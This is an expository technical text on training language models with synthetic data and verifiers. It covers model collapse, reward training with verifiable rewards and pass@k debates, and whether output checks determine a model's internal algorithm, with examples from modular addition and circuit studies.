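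In early work on very small models trained on TinyStories, Eldan and Li found that individual neurons and attention heads (components that move information between tokens) had recognisable roles. They linked this to the models having few neurons and layers, so the type of text may not be the reason. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports that neurons in five-layer models trained on the same stories respond to surface grammar, the states of characters and simple story conventions. Models of this size cannot represent much knowledge of the world, so it is unclear whether concepts like momentum would be as easy to find in a larger model.

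The closest comparison uses sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. People can often name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) started with the language models Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. For five rounds, they trained one copy of each model on its own output and another copy on the same amount of fresh human text.

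Autoencoders fitted to the original models described the copies trained on synthetic text less and less accurately. Accuracy fell more than it did for the copies trained on human text, and in Gemma it fell most in the late layer. Gupte and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by retraining the autoencoders on the new models, which shows that a small number of features could still describe the models' activity.

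Individual features did not recover as well in Pythia. Even after retraining, probes limited to the best one, two or five features still did worse in the copy trained on synthetic text. Probes with access to all features did about equally well in both copies, so the information was still present but less concentrated in single features.

Gupte and colleagues explain with a simplified linear model how this can happen. Suppose that one feature equals momentum, m, and another equals temperature, t, and that the two are uncorrelated and have the same variance. An autoencoder could replace them with

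(m + t) / √2 and (m − t) / √2

and reconstruct the model's activity equally well. A probe that uses both new features still recovers momentum exactly, but a probe that uses only one of them has an R² of 0.5. People would also find it harder to name either feature.

In Gemma, retraining the autoencoder repaired most of the damage to single-feature probes, and experiments that altered features gave mixed results. The loss of concentration may therefore be specific to Pythia, or to the one layer Gupte and colleagues studied. They also trained each copy only once, so their error bars don't cover differences between training runs.

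This experiment used raw text that a model generated without a curriculum, seed documents or filtering. Both models also became much worse at predicting human writing. After five rounds, Pythia's perplexity (higher means worse prediction) was 2.13 times that of a copy trained on human text, and the ratio for Gemma was 1.46. The change in Pythia's features could be part of this general decline, which a well-built textbook corpus might avoid.

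## What a verifier adds to model-generated math and code

Text generated by a teacher model can't contain more information about the world than the teacher and its sources do. A verifier can raise that limit because its result can depend on something the teacher never learned.

### One bit per verdict

Rejection sampling and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards both repeat a loop of proposing solutions, checking them, keeping or rewarding those that pass, and retraining the model.

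If a model solves a problem with probability q, a yes-or-no verdict on one attempt gives on average

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

bits of information, which is never more than one. For the model that solved 17 × 24 in three of eight attempts, a verdict is worth 0.95 bits. For a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts it is worth 0.011 bits, and for one that always succeeds or always fails it is worth nothing.

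Whether this information concerns the world depends on what the verifier checks against. The teacher in the Lyon bridge example has an 80 percent chance of being right about the opening date, and its documents leave 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the real one. A verifier that compares one of these documents with the inscription on the bridge removes all of that uncertainty. If the teacher grades its own document, the verdict depends only on the teacher, so the data processing inequality still applies. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) likewise argues that a closed loop, in which a model generates its own training signals, cannot add information on its own.

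Mathematics is a special case because its answers follow from rules, as the product of 17 and 24 follows from the rules of arithmetic. A perfect reasoner who knew the rules would learn nothing from a verifier's verdict, but a model that is right three times in eight does learn something, because it can't yet reliably work out what the rules imply.

### Retraining toward the verifier's centre

Most verifiers are imperfect. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyse what happens then in linear regression, where the mathematics is manageable. Real data follow

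y = xᵀθ* + ξ

where x is a list of inputs, θ* holds the true coefficients and ξ is normally distributed noise with variance σ². The verifier's knowledge is a ball with centre c and radius r, that is, all θ with ‖θ − c‖ ≤ r. The true θ* lies somewhere inside, and its distance from c is the verifier's bias. The verifier accepts an example (x, y) if

|y − xᵀc| ≤ r‖x‖ + s

where s is an allowance for noise. It never reveals c or r, only its verdicts.

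The model starts as an ordinary least-squares fit to real data. It generates synthetic examples, discards those that the verifier rejects, refits to the accepted ones alone, and repeats. Along each direction of the input space, the expected squared error after one round, in units of σ², is approximately

m₂/n + m₁² + (m₁m₃ + m₂²)/μ²

compared with 1/μ² for the original fit. Here n is the number of accepted examples in that direction, and μ² measures how much real data covered it. The three m's describe what the filter does to noise around the true value: m₁ is the average shift, m₂ is the share of the variance that remains, and m₃ measures skew.

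An unbiased verifier makes m₁ and m₃ zero. Since m₂ is always below 1, enough synthetic data then brings the error below that of the original fit. A biased verifier adds m₁² to the error, which no amount of synthetic data removes. One round therefore helps if the filter reduces variance more than it adds bias.

Over many rounds, the bias decides the outcome. Yi and colleagues prove that after k rounds the estimate θₖ satisfies

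E‖θₖ − c‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ E‖θ₀ − c‖² + dσ² Σⱼ ρ^(2(k−j)−1) / nⱼ

where ρ is a constant below 1, d is the number of coefficients, nⱼ is the number of accepted examples per direction in round j, and the sum runs from j = 0 to k − 1. If nⱼ grows without limit, the estimate converges on c. The true θ* does not appear in the bound at all.

In a simple example, one coefficient has a true value of 1.0, x is always 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The verifier's centre is 1.2 and its radius is 0.2, so it assumes a range of 1.0 to 1.4, which includes the true value. With a noise allowance of 0.8, it accepts any y between 0.2 and 2.2. A few real observations give a first estimate of 0.6, and each round has enough accepted examples for random variation to average out.

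| Round | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 0.20 |

The estimate passes close to the truth on its way to the verifier's centre. A developer who stopped after one round would have an excellent model, but would need to test against real data to know when to stop. Even an estimate that started at exactly 1.0 would move to 1.14 in the first round. With a more tolerant verifier, which accepted anything within 2 of its centre, the estimate would close about 23 percent of the remaining distance per round instead of 71 percent, but it would still end at 1.2. On average over random first estimates, one round with the stricter verifier helps only if the developer started with fewer than about 45 real observations.

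Yi and colleagues also prove that a one-sided verifier is worse than a biased one. If the verifier rejects only values above some limit, the estimate eventually falls below any given value.

They tested these predictions on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. An image generator started with 500 real images. The verifier was a second network trained to tell real digits from generated ones. In each round, the generator retrained on the 10 percent of its images for each digit that the verifier scored highest. After 40 rounds with the best verifier, which was trained on 60,000 real images, the generator scored 21.2 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. A generator trained on all 60,000 scored 17.6. Without filtering, the images degraded badly, and with weaker verifiers, they stopped improving early or got worse. A second measure, of how well the generator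 accounts for real test images, improved for 10 to 15 rounds and then worsened, much as in the example.

In another test, the small language model SmolLM2-135M generated summaries of news articles and was retrained on the one-eighth that shared the most words with human-written summaries. Its test score rose over the first few rounds and then levelled off, while a copy retrained without filtering stayed near its starting score. This verifier compared the model's summaries with the human-written ones, so it passed on information about the human wording, whether or not the human summaries were accurate.

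Yi and colleagues distinguish their setting from reward maximisation, where a model counts as good if it earns reward, whether or not it recovers the process that generated the real data. In the one-coefficient example, retraining keeps the noise fixed and moves the estimate to 1.2. A model that maximised acceptance and could reduce its own noise might end up with any estimate between 0.2 and 2.2 and still have every output accepted. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

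### Proof checkers, answer keys and test suites

Verifiers for mathematics and code differ in what their acceptance establishes.

| Verifier | What acceptance establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Every step follows from the axioms under the rules of a formal system | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |
| Answer key | The final answer matches the stored one | Faulty reasoning, or an error in the key |
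| Test suite | The program gives the expected results on the tested inputs | Errors on any other input |

For example, a sorting program that wrongly deletes repeated entries passes every test if none of the test lists contains a repeat.

Answer keys accept some solutions whose reasoning is wrong. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) read the solutions to problems that models rarely solved. A reward-trained model reached the right answer on 25 such grade-school problems, but on two of them it never did so by correct reasoning. The same was true of two out of six problems from a harder competition.

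Checkers that use answer keys also reject some correct work. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that a model without reward training scored higher on every benchmark when they relaxed the rule about where in a response the answer must appear. Part of the apparent gain from brief reward training may therefore come from learning to present answers in the form the checker requires.

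Checking answers against a correct key doesn't show that a model solved the problem if the prompt gives the answer away. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) describes a benchmark on diagnosing failed training runs. In an early version, the prompts leaked the answers, and a simple keyword rule earned a perfect score. After Sagtani and Garg fixed the leak, the same rule scored 0.296.

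Checking answers by running code can also fail. In *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote Python programs and learned to predict their output, with the real output as the answer key. Without a filter, many of the programs depended on things like random ordering or the display of decimals, so they had no single correct output. The model's accuracy fell from 0.14 to 0.002.

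As with a teacher's mistakes, the verifier's consistent errors do more harm than its random ones, because the student can learn them as rules.

### What the verifier does not choose

A verifier only checks solutions that the teacher model generates, so it removes the wrong ones but keeps the relative frequencies of the correct ones, along with their notation and style. Suppose a teacher calculates 17 × 24 as 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 in 30 percent of attempts, as 20.5² − 3.5² in 3 percent, and gets it wrong in the rest. After filtering, the two correct methods make up 91 and 9 percent of the corpus, still in a ratio of ten to one. If the verifier accepts a share a of the teacher's output, the filtered distribution's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the teacher's is log(1/a), the smallest possible for a distribution that contains only accepted solutions.

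Repeated reward training can strengthen a model's preference for some correct solutions over others. Chen and colleagues explain that the model receives more rewards for the correct solutions it samples more often, so it comes to produce the rarer ones even less.

People or models also choose the problems. A million correct solutions about whole numbers give a student model no direct practice in geometry. Someone also has to express each problem in a form that the verifier can check. In the proof checker Lean, for instance, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both are declared as natural numbers. Someone who overlooks this convention may write a statement that has a valid proof but doesn't mean what they intended.

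### The dispute over new abilities

If the verifier only selects among a model's own proposals, reward training might add no abilities. Researchers study this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A problem with success probability q contributes 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ to this share on average. For example, a model that solves each of two problems 2 percent of the time has a pass@1 of 2 percent and a pass@256 of 99 percent. If reward training raises the success rate to 90 percent on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 45 percent but pass@256 falls to 50 percent.

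Yue and colleagues found that, in mathematics, code and visual reasoning, reward-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but their base models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts, one 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems in a mathematics benchmark than its reward-trained version. The base model was also likely to write the reward-trained models' solutions, although the researchers checked this on only two problems.

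A model trained to imitate solutions written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, beat its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that such distillation can teach a model new ways of reasoning, whereas reward training, as practised at the time, made existing ones more likely.

One early reply, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), objects that pass@k counts lucky guesses as correct. It found gains from reward training at every k when both the reasoning and the answer had to be right. The solutions that Yue and colleagues checked by hand suggest that lucky guesses are a minority, but the sample was small.

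Chen and colleagues accept that pass@256 falls overall but dispute what this means. If a model solves a problem even once in eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is already almost 1, so further training on that problem can hardly raise it. During training, a model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped being able to solve a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

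A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If it solves the problem once in a thousand attempts on average, it will fail all 256 attempts 77 percent of the time. Some of the apparently new abilities may therefore be ones the model already had but rarely showed.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues tried to reconcile the two sides in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (November 2026). They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on either easy or hard problems and compared its pass@128 with the base model's. Training on easy problems lowered pass@128 on all three benchmarks, by 1.8 to 4.7 points. Training on hard problems raised it by 1.1 and 0.2 points on two benchmarks and lowered it by 0.9 on the third. As training on hard problems continued, the model solved more of the hard problems that the base model could not, but it forgot easier ones. On this account, gains are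 most visible in subjects where the base model is weak and has little to forget. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) likewise concludes that the limits depend on the base model, the task and the length of training.

Selection can also build abilities in stages. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right 10 percent of the time, it finds the whole solution once in ten billion attempts, so the verifier has almost no correct solutions to reward. If training on easier problems first raises the success rate on each step to 90 percent, the model finds the whole solution in about 35 percent of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses this reasoning to argue for training on easier problems before harder ones.

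Experiments on combining skills give mixed results:

- In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40 to 69 percent.
- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models learned to build arithmetic expressions with structures they had not met in training.
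- In *Select and Improve* (2026), reward training extended two-part problems to longer chains only if the model had first seen demonstrations of two-part problems. Without them it made no progress, even though the model had the separate skills.
- *OMEGA* (2025) reports strong gains on familiar skills but accuracy near zero in most tests that required a new strategy.

A model already trained on demonstrations may gain little from a verifier. On the diagnosis benchmark of Sagtani and Garg, training on 1,200 correct examples raised a small model's score from 0.309 to 0.828. Sixty steps of reward training then raised it only to 0.830, and the same reward training without demonstrations reached only 0.325. The method learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same problem, but most of the remaining errors were identical in every attempt, which left little to learn from. This was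 one short run with perfect demonstrations, which are hard to get for difficult problems.

The evidence suggests that standard reward training mostly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach. It can also help the model solve problems it couldn't solve before, if the training problems are hard enough to be informative but not so hard that the model always fails. Most of these experiments used small models and narrow sets of problems, so they don't establish the limits of larger training runs.

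### Problems that models set themselves

A model can also write its own problems. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model as both proposer and solver. As proposer, the model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to obtain the output. As solver, it is given two of the three and must work out the output, a suitable input or the program. Python then checks the answer. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always or never succeeds. For example, a problem solved in one of eight attempts earns 0.875.

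This training raised the average mathematics scores of two 7-billion-parameter models by 10.9 and 15.2 points, even though it used only code problems. On the combined average for mathematics and code, the system scored 1.8 points higher than earlier models trained on human-selected problems. Zhao and colleagues describe the method as using no external data, but this refers only to the new training stage. The models had already learned from human text and code, which influenced the programs they wrote, and running those programs in Python determined the results.

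Models that set their own training problems can also produce poor ones. According to *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), proposers rewarded only for difficulty drift toward artificially complicated problems that teach the solver little. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that proposers without a verifier tend to favour tidy, familiar tasks like those in their pretraining data.

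Pu and colleagues found that checking the problems matters even more than checking the answers. Their filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. With the filter, accuracy reached 0.71 when the reward depended on the real output, and still reached 0.67 when it depended only on agreement among the model's own answers. Without the filter, training failed under both rewards. Under the agreement reward, the model's answers became almost unanimous and almost always wrong within about 200 steps. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes collapse as the default outcome when either the filter or the reward is no longer grounded in reality.

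### The world a verified student learns

A verifier therefore pushes a student toward whatever the verifier checks against, which is a formal system for a proof checker, a list of answers for an answer key, and correct behaviour on the tested inputs for a test suite. Among the methods the verifier accepts, the student still tends to use those that its teacher or base model already used most often. If students of different teachers agree on which theorems have proofs, the proof checker can explain the agreement. If they also tend to produce the same proofs, the reason may be a common source of proposals.

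None of these verifiers checks claims against physical observations. A proof checker can confirm that a predicted orbit follows from Newton's law of gravitation, but the law's prediction for Mercury is slightly wrong. A student model trained on such proofs would learn Newton's equations correctly and make the same error about Mercury, unless its other data included observations of the planet.

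## Whether checking outputs fixes the internal algorithm

A verifier's reward depends only on the problem and the model's answer, and training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the average reward. Two sets of parameters that give the same answer to every problem therefore earn the same reward, however different their internal algorithms are. Checking outputs thus leaves the algorithm underdetermined, meaning that several algorithms fit the rewards equally well. If trained models still end up with the same algorithm, something other than the reward must be the cause, such as their architecture, training method or starting point.

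### Two ways to add on a circle

Researchers have studied this most closely in modular addition, where numbers wrap around, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a twelve-hour clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add modulo 59. They trained the networks on correct answers rather than rewards, but the problem is the same because any two networks that always answer correctly score equally well.

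Both algorithms in the paper's title place each number a on a circle, at the point

E(a) = (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/59

where the frequency k is a whole number that sets how far apart consecutive numbers lie. A network usually has several circles with different frequencies.

The clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, adds the two angles. It relies on identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb, so the network has to multiply its inputs, which the attention mechanism makes possible. The network then gives each candidate answer c a score, or logit:

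Q(clock) = cos(w(a + b − c))

The pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint of the two points, which lies inside the circle:

(E(a) + E(b)) / 2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint's direction gives half of the summed angle, except that the first factor may be negative and flip it to the opposite side. The network doubles the angle, which also removes this ambiguity, by using the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. It needs only absolute values for this, and ordinary neurons compute those easily. The resulting logit is

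Q(pizza) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the same for every c, so the same answer wins unless the factor is zero. But it makes the size of the logits depend on a − b. On a twelve-hour dial with k = 1, the logits are:

| Sum | a − b | Clock: correct answer | Clock: runner-up | Pizza: correct answer | Pizza: runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 = 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
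| 10 + 3 = 1 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 7 + 1 = 8 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, 7 and 1 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the dial and has no direction. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, and when one circle works poorly, the others can compensate. One pizza network that Zhong and colleagues analysed used frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For a − b = 29, the extra factors are 0.44, 0.08 and 0.39, so the second circle is nearly useless but the other two still work. This network was right 32.8 percent of the time with only one circle kept, and 91.4 percent with three. The complete network made no mistakes.

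Clock and pizza networks therefore both match the answer key on all 3,481 pairs of numbers. Zhong and colleagues told them apart by their logits and gradients. For single circles of the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in the logits and the clock formula about 75 percent. A verifier that grades randomly sampled answers would detect a little of the difference, because smaller gaps between logits lead to more sampling errors. But a network can remove those errors by multiplying all its logits by a large constant, without changing its algorithm.

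The architecture largely determined which algorithm a network learned. Zhong and colleagues blended learned attention with uniform attention, which weights all tokens equally. Networks with mostly learned attention used the clock algorithm and those with mostly uniform attention used the pizza algorithm, with an abrupt change between the two. Many networks used neither. Among transformers with perfect validation accuracy, only 34 percent of those with one layer placed the numbers on circles, as did 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

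Real pizza networks are also more like clocks than the formulas suggest. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* that these networks add weaker circles at twice each main frequency. The added circles are strongest where the main circle fails, so the combined logits look more like a clock's. The researchers also explained how the neurons double the angle. Each neuron contributes roughly the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and the sum of these areas approximates an integral equal to ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)).

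### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks, pizzas and plain networks without attention carry out the same abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem reconstructs a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 14 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5. The first remainder narrows it to 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14, and the second to 3, 8 or 13, so the number must be 8.

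Each list is a coset, a set of numbers with the same remainder. This method cannot work exactly for 59, which is prime and has no smaller factors to divide by. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the network's circles. At frequency 17, for example, adding 7 moves a number one fifty-ninth of the way around, because 17 × 7 = 119 = 2 × 59 + 1, so 45, 52, 0, 7 and 14 are neighbours on that circle. A neuron tuned to this frequency responds to a run of neighbours like this one. Neurons at other frequencies respond to different runs, and the correct answer is the number that is in all of them.

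McCracken and colleagues prove that, if each neuron responds as a sine wave of one frequency, the number of frequencies a network needs grows only logarithmically with the modulus. For modulus 59, their bound shows that five random frequencies are enough to give a 90 percent chance that the correct logit is at least 0.5 ahead of every wrong one, out of a maximum of 5. The number of frequencies in trained networks of all three designs grew roughly logarithmically. Replacing the real neurons with idealised waves usually left the networks' accuracy intact, although deeper transformers needed a more complicated formula after the first layer.

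So the number of algorithms depends on the level of description. McCracken and colleagues draw a comparison to breadth-first search, which is the same algorithm whether it uses a linked list or a queue. Clock and pizza are one algorithm at that level but two at the level of operations, because clock multiplies its inputs and pizza takes absolute values. Predicting which sums will fail if a circle is damaged requires the lower-level description, because only pizza is weak on nearly opposite numbers.

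Requiring correct answers does not explain even the agreement at the higher level, because a lookup table with 3,481 entries would also give every correct answer without using circles or cosets. The networks tend to use sine waves because of how they learn. McCracken and colleagues do not know why some designs learn a few frequencies while others learn all of them.

### Nearly equal outputs, different representations

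A theorem by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, extends the problem beyond arithmetic. It covers models that represent each input x by a vector f(x) and each possible answer y by a vector g(y), and calculate probabilities from their inner product:

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

If two next-token language models give exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors span the whole representation space, earlier work proved that their representations match up to an invertible linear map. Nielsen and colleagues prove that this can fail when the probabilities are only nearly equal. For any positive threshold, however small, there are two models whose Kullback–Leibler divergence is below it but whose representations no linear map can match.

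Four answers are enough to illustrate their construction. In one model, the vectors for answers A, B, C and D point to twelve, three, six and nine o'clock, each with length 10. Each question's vector has length 1 and points at its correct answer. This model gives the correct answer a probability of 99.99 percent. A second model is the same except that the answer and question vectors for B have swapped places with those for C. It is just as accurate, and the divergence between the two models is only about 0.0005 nats. But questions about A now point in the opposite direction from those about B instead of those about C, and no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. Lengthening the answer vectors brings the divergence arbitrarily close to zero without changing the question vectors.

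A yes-or-no check constrains representations even less, because it does not fix the probabilities of individual wrong answers, or of different correct ones. Nielsen and colleagues show in a corollary that when each input has a single correct answer, much like in an answer key, two models can both come arbitrarily close to a perfect score and still have very different representations.

Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance, based on log probabilities. Models that are close under this distance are guaranteed to have similar representations. Even very unlikely answers affect it. In the example, the two models' probabilities of answering B to a question about A differ by a factor of about 22,000, although both are tiny. In principle, a student that matches all of its teacher's probabilities has less freedom in how it represents things than a student that only has to satisfy a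 verifier. Text sampled from the teacher rarely contains very unlikely answers, so it adds little of this constraint.

The theorem shows what can happen but not how often. Nielsen and colleagues found image classifiers with similar accuracy but quite different representations. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations, so larger networks may have less of this problem in practice.

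### Circuits in networks with perfect scores

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. They trained each network to report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. Each had six hidden units, and all 30 reached 100 percent accuracy.

To find out which units carried the running result, He and colleagues fed a network two different sequences and copied the activity of some units from one run into the other. If the output then followed the sequence the activity came from, those units carried the result. In each network, they looked for the smallest set of units for which this worked more than 90 percent of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

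Language models differed in a similar way. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. OpenAI's GPT-2 small needed three attention heads to carry the answer, while five models with the same architecture but different training data and random seeds each needed two. All six were between 98.9 and 99.8 percent accurate. With a stricter threshold of 95 percent, even models that differed only in their random seed needed different numbers of heads.

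These counts do not establish that the networks use different algorithms. One network may store a running result in three units while another stores the same result in two. The counts also change abruptly when a set of units crosses the threshold. This happened during training in ten of the recurrent networks while their accuracy stayed the same.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, give a further reason for caution, which is that extracted circuits can differ even when the underlying mechanism is the same. They automatically extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, in which a model that has seen A B C D earlier must continue A B C with D. Circuits extracted with rare tokens had different connections from those extracted with common ones, but so did circuits from repeated extractions with equally common tokens. Each circuit also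 worked on the other tokens, and in all but the smallest model, the connections that most circuits shared were enough for at least 99 percent of the performance. The same tests did detect a difference in a separate set of transformers that used different components for two different rules.

Bayat Makou and colleagues showed that a difference between two circuit diagrams may come from the extraction method. They compared circuits within one model, so they did not show that separately trained models share a mechanism.

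Several explanations of how a network computes its outputs may fit, even with complete access to the network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could calculate this as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", for instance. They tested two candidate algorithms by changing the network's internal activity and checking whether its output changed as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms matched perfectly, each at several places in the network. They also started from parts of the network and looked for interpretations, and found many parts that could compute the function alone, each with several consistent interpretations.

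### Two networks that draw the same skull

Both algorithms in *The Clock and the Pizza* are orderly, but Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that a network can give perfect outputs with disorderly internals. Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that networks trained toward a fixed objective tend to split a single concept into disconnected copies and tie together things that should be independent. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which the network encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate.

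Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. A small neural network drew each image by turning each pixel's coordinates into a colour, and the software randomly changed the networks whose images visitors chose. One series of choices led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train an equivalent network, starting from new random weights, to reproduce the skull.

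This is distillation under ideal conditions, because the student's training data included the teacher's output for every pixel. The student drew an effectively identical skull but worked very differently inside. In the teacher, which was evolved, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and changing a single weight could open the mouth or make the skull wink. The student's neurons showed irregular patches, with symmetry appearing only at the output, and changing its weights distorted the image. So a student trained on a teacher's complete output need not learn the teacher's internal algorithm.

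Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast for two other images, but the networks were very small, and whether language models have the same problem is largely conjecture. As a hint that language models do, the researchers report that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. An ordinary verifier would catch that failure because it shows in the output.

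*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Picbreeder experiment with vision-language models in place of the human visitors. The paper examined one network that drew a skull. Most changes to its weights still left something like a skull, so it seemed less fractured than the network trained by gradient descent, but no weight cleanly controlled the mouth or eyes. The result suggests that a more orderly network can emerge without people. It does not isolate the cause, because the new skull was cruder and evolution, unlike gradient descent, also changed the network's architecture.

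Because of such hidden differences, two models that a verifier cannot tell apart may give different answers after identical further training. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, started with pairs of networks that gave matching outputs. They repeatedly trained each network toward a variation of its original pattern and back again, using only part of the input range, and measured the damage to its outputs on the rest. The unified networks forgot substantially less. For example, a network built by hand to compute |x| can store one slope for both sides of zero, so training on positive numbers changes both sides together. The advantage depended on the new data fitting the network's organisation, and a sudden large change of slope could still break it.

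### What narrows the choice

Verifiers still rule out many algorithms. If reward training covers many tasks, only algorithms that succeed on all of them earn full reward. Huh and colleagues describe this many-tasks pressure. Harder tests on unseen problems also rule out algorithms. For example, |x| equals a zigzag that repeats every two units on inputs between −1 and 1, but a test at x = 1.5 separates them because |x| gives 1.5 and the zigzag gives 0.5.

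Testing on unseen problems can expose memorisation, the most important alternative it can detect. In *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), a transformer learned division modulo 97. It reached 99 percent accuracy on its training problems in fewer than 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on unseen problems stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps and reached 99 percent only after about 79,000. From the time the network had learned the training problems, a verifier that graded only those problems would have given it nearly the same marks, although its internal algorithm changed completely. But checking outputs cannot distinguish algorithms that agree on every input, such as the ideal clock algorithm and an ideal pizza algorithm with enough circles.

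Limited capacity also works against memorisation. A table for addition modulo n needs n² entries, while a circle needs only two coordinates for each number. At n = 59, the table needs 3,481 entries and each circle needs 118 coordinates. At n = 5,900, the figures are about 35 million and 11,800. A network too small to hold the table has to learn a rule instead, but that rule could be either the clock or the pizza algorithm, since both would fit.

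Greater capacity does not always have the same effect, either. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention before they switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent builds solutions from reusable parts only within a narrow range of depth and connectivity.

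A bias toward simplicity can favour one algorithm over another that gives the same answers, because it acts on the parameters or the internal activity. Weight decay, a common example, penalises large weights. Sheppard and colleagues went further by training a second network to compress the first one's internal activity, then training the first to be easy to compress as well as correct. On an image task, this made the internals more regular and left the outputs nearly identical. In division modulo 97, the typical run learned to solve unseen problems in about one-twelfth as many steps as with weight decay alone. This training signal depends on the network's internals, so checking its answers cannot supply it. The simplest algorithm for a network also may not be the one people would find simplest.

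In current reward training, the pretrained model that training starts from probably does the most to determine which algorithm the final model uses. If a base model already has a circuit that adds correctly, the verifier creates no pressure to replace it. Two models trained from that base are therefore likely to keep the same circuit, so a shared base model is a confounder here, as it is in distillation. Researchers could separate its influence from the verifier's by giving the same reward training to several independently pretrained models. If the models' algorithms became more alike during reward training, that training would have contributed to their similarity.

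### Checking every written step

Some verifiers check the reasoning as well as the answer. Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 by writing:

17 × 20 = 340  
17 × 4 = 68  
340 + 68 = 408

A step checker checks each line, so it rejects a solution to 17 × 24 that reaches the correct answer, 408, through two errors that cancel out. Writing out the steps also changes what the model has to compute, since it can add the 340 and 68 already in the text instead of doing the multiplication in one step.

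But the checker does not determine how the model produces each line. The model might add 340 and 68 digit by digit, combine a rough estimate with an exact last digit, or recall the sum. It might also have worked out 408 before writing the first line, then written steps that lead there. All of these methods earn the same reward if they produce the same text. Smaller steps leave less to compute between lines, but even the smallest step requires some internal computation that is not checked.

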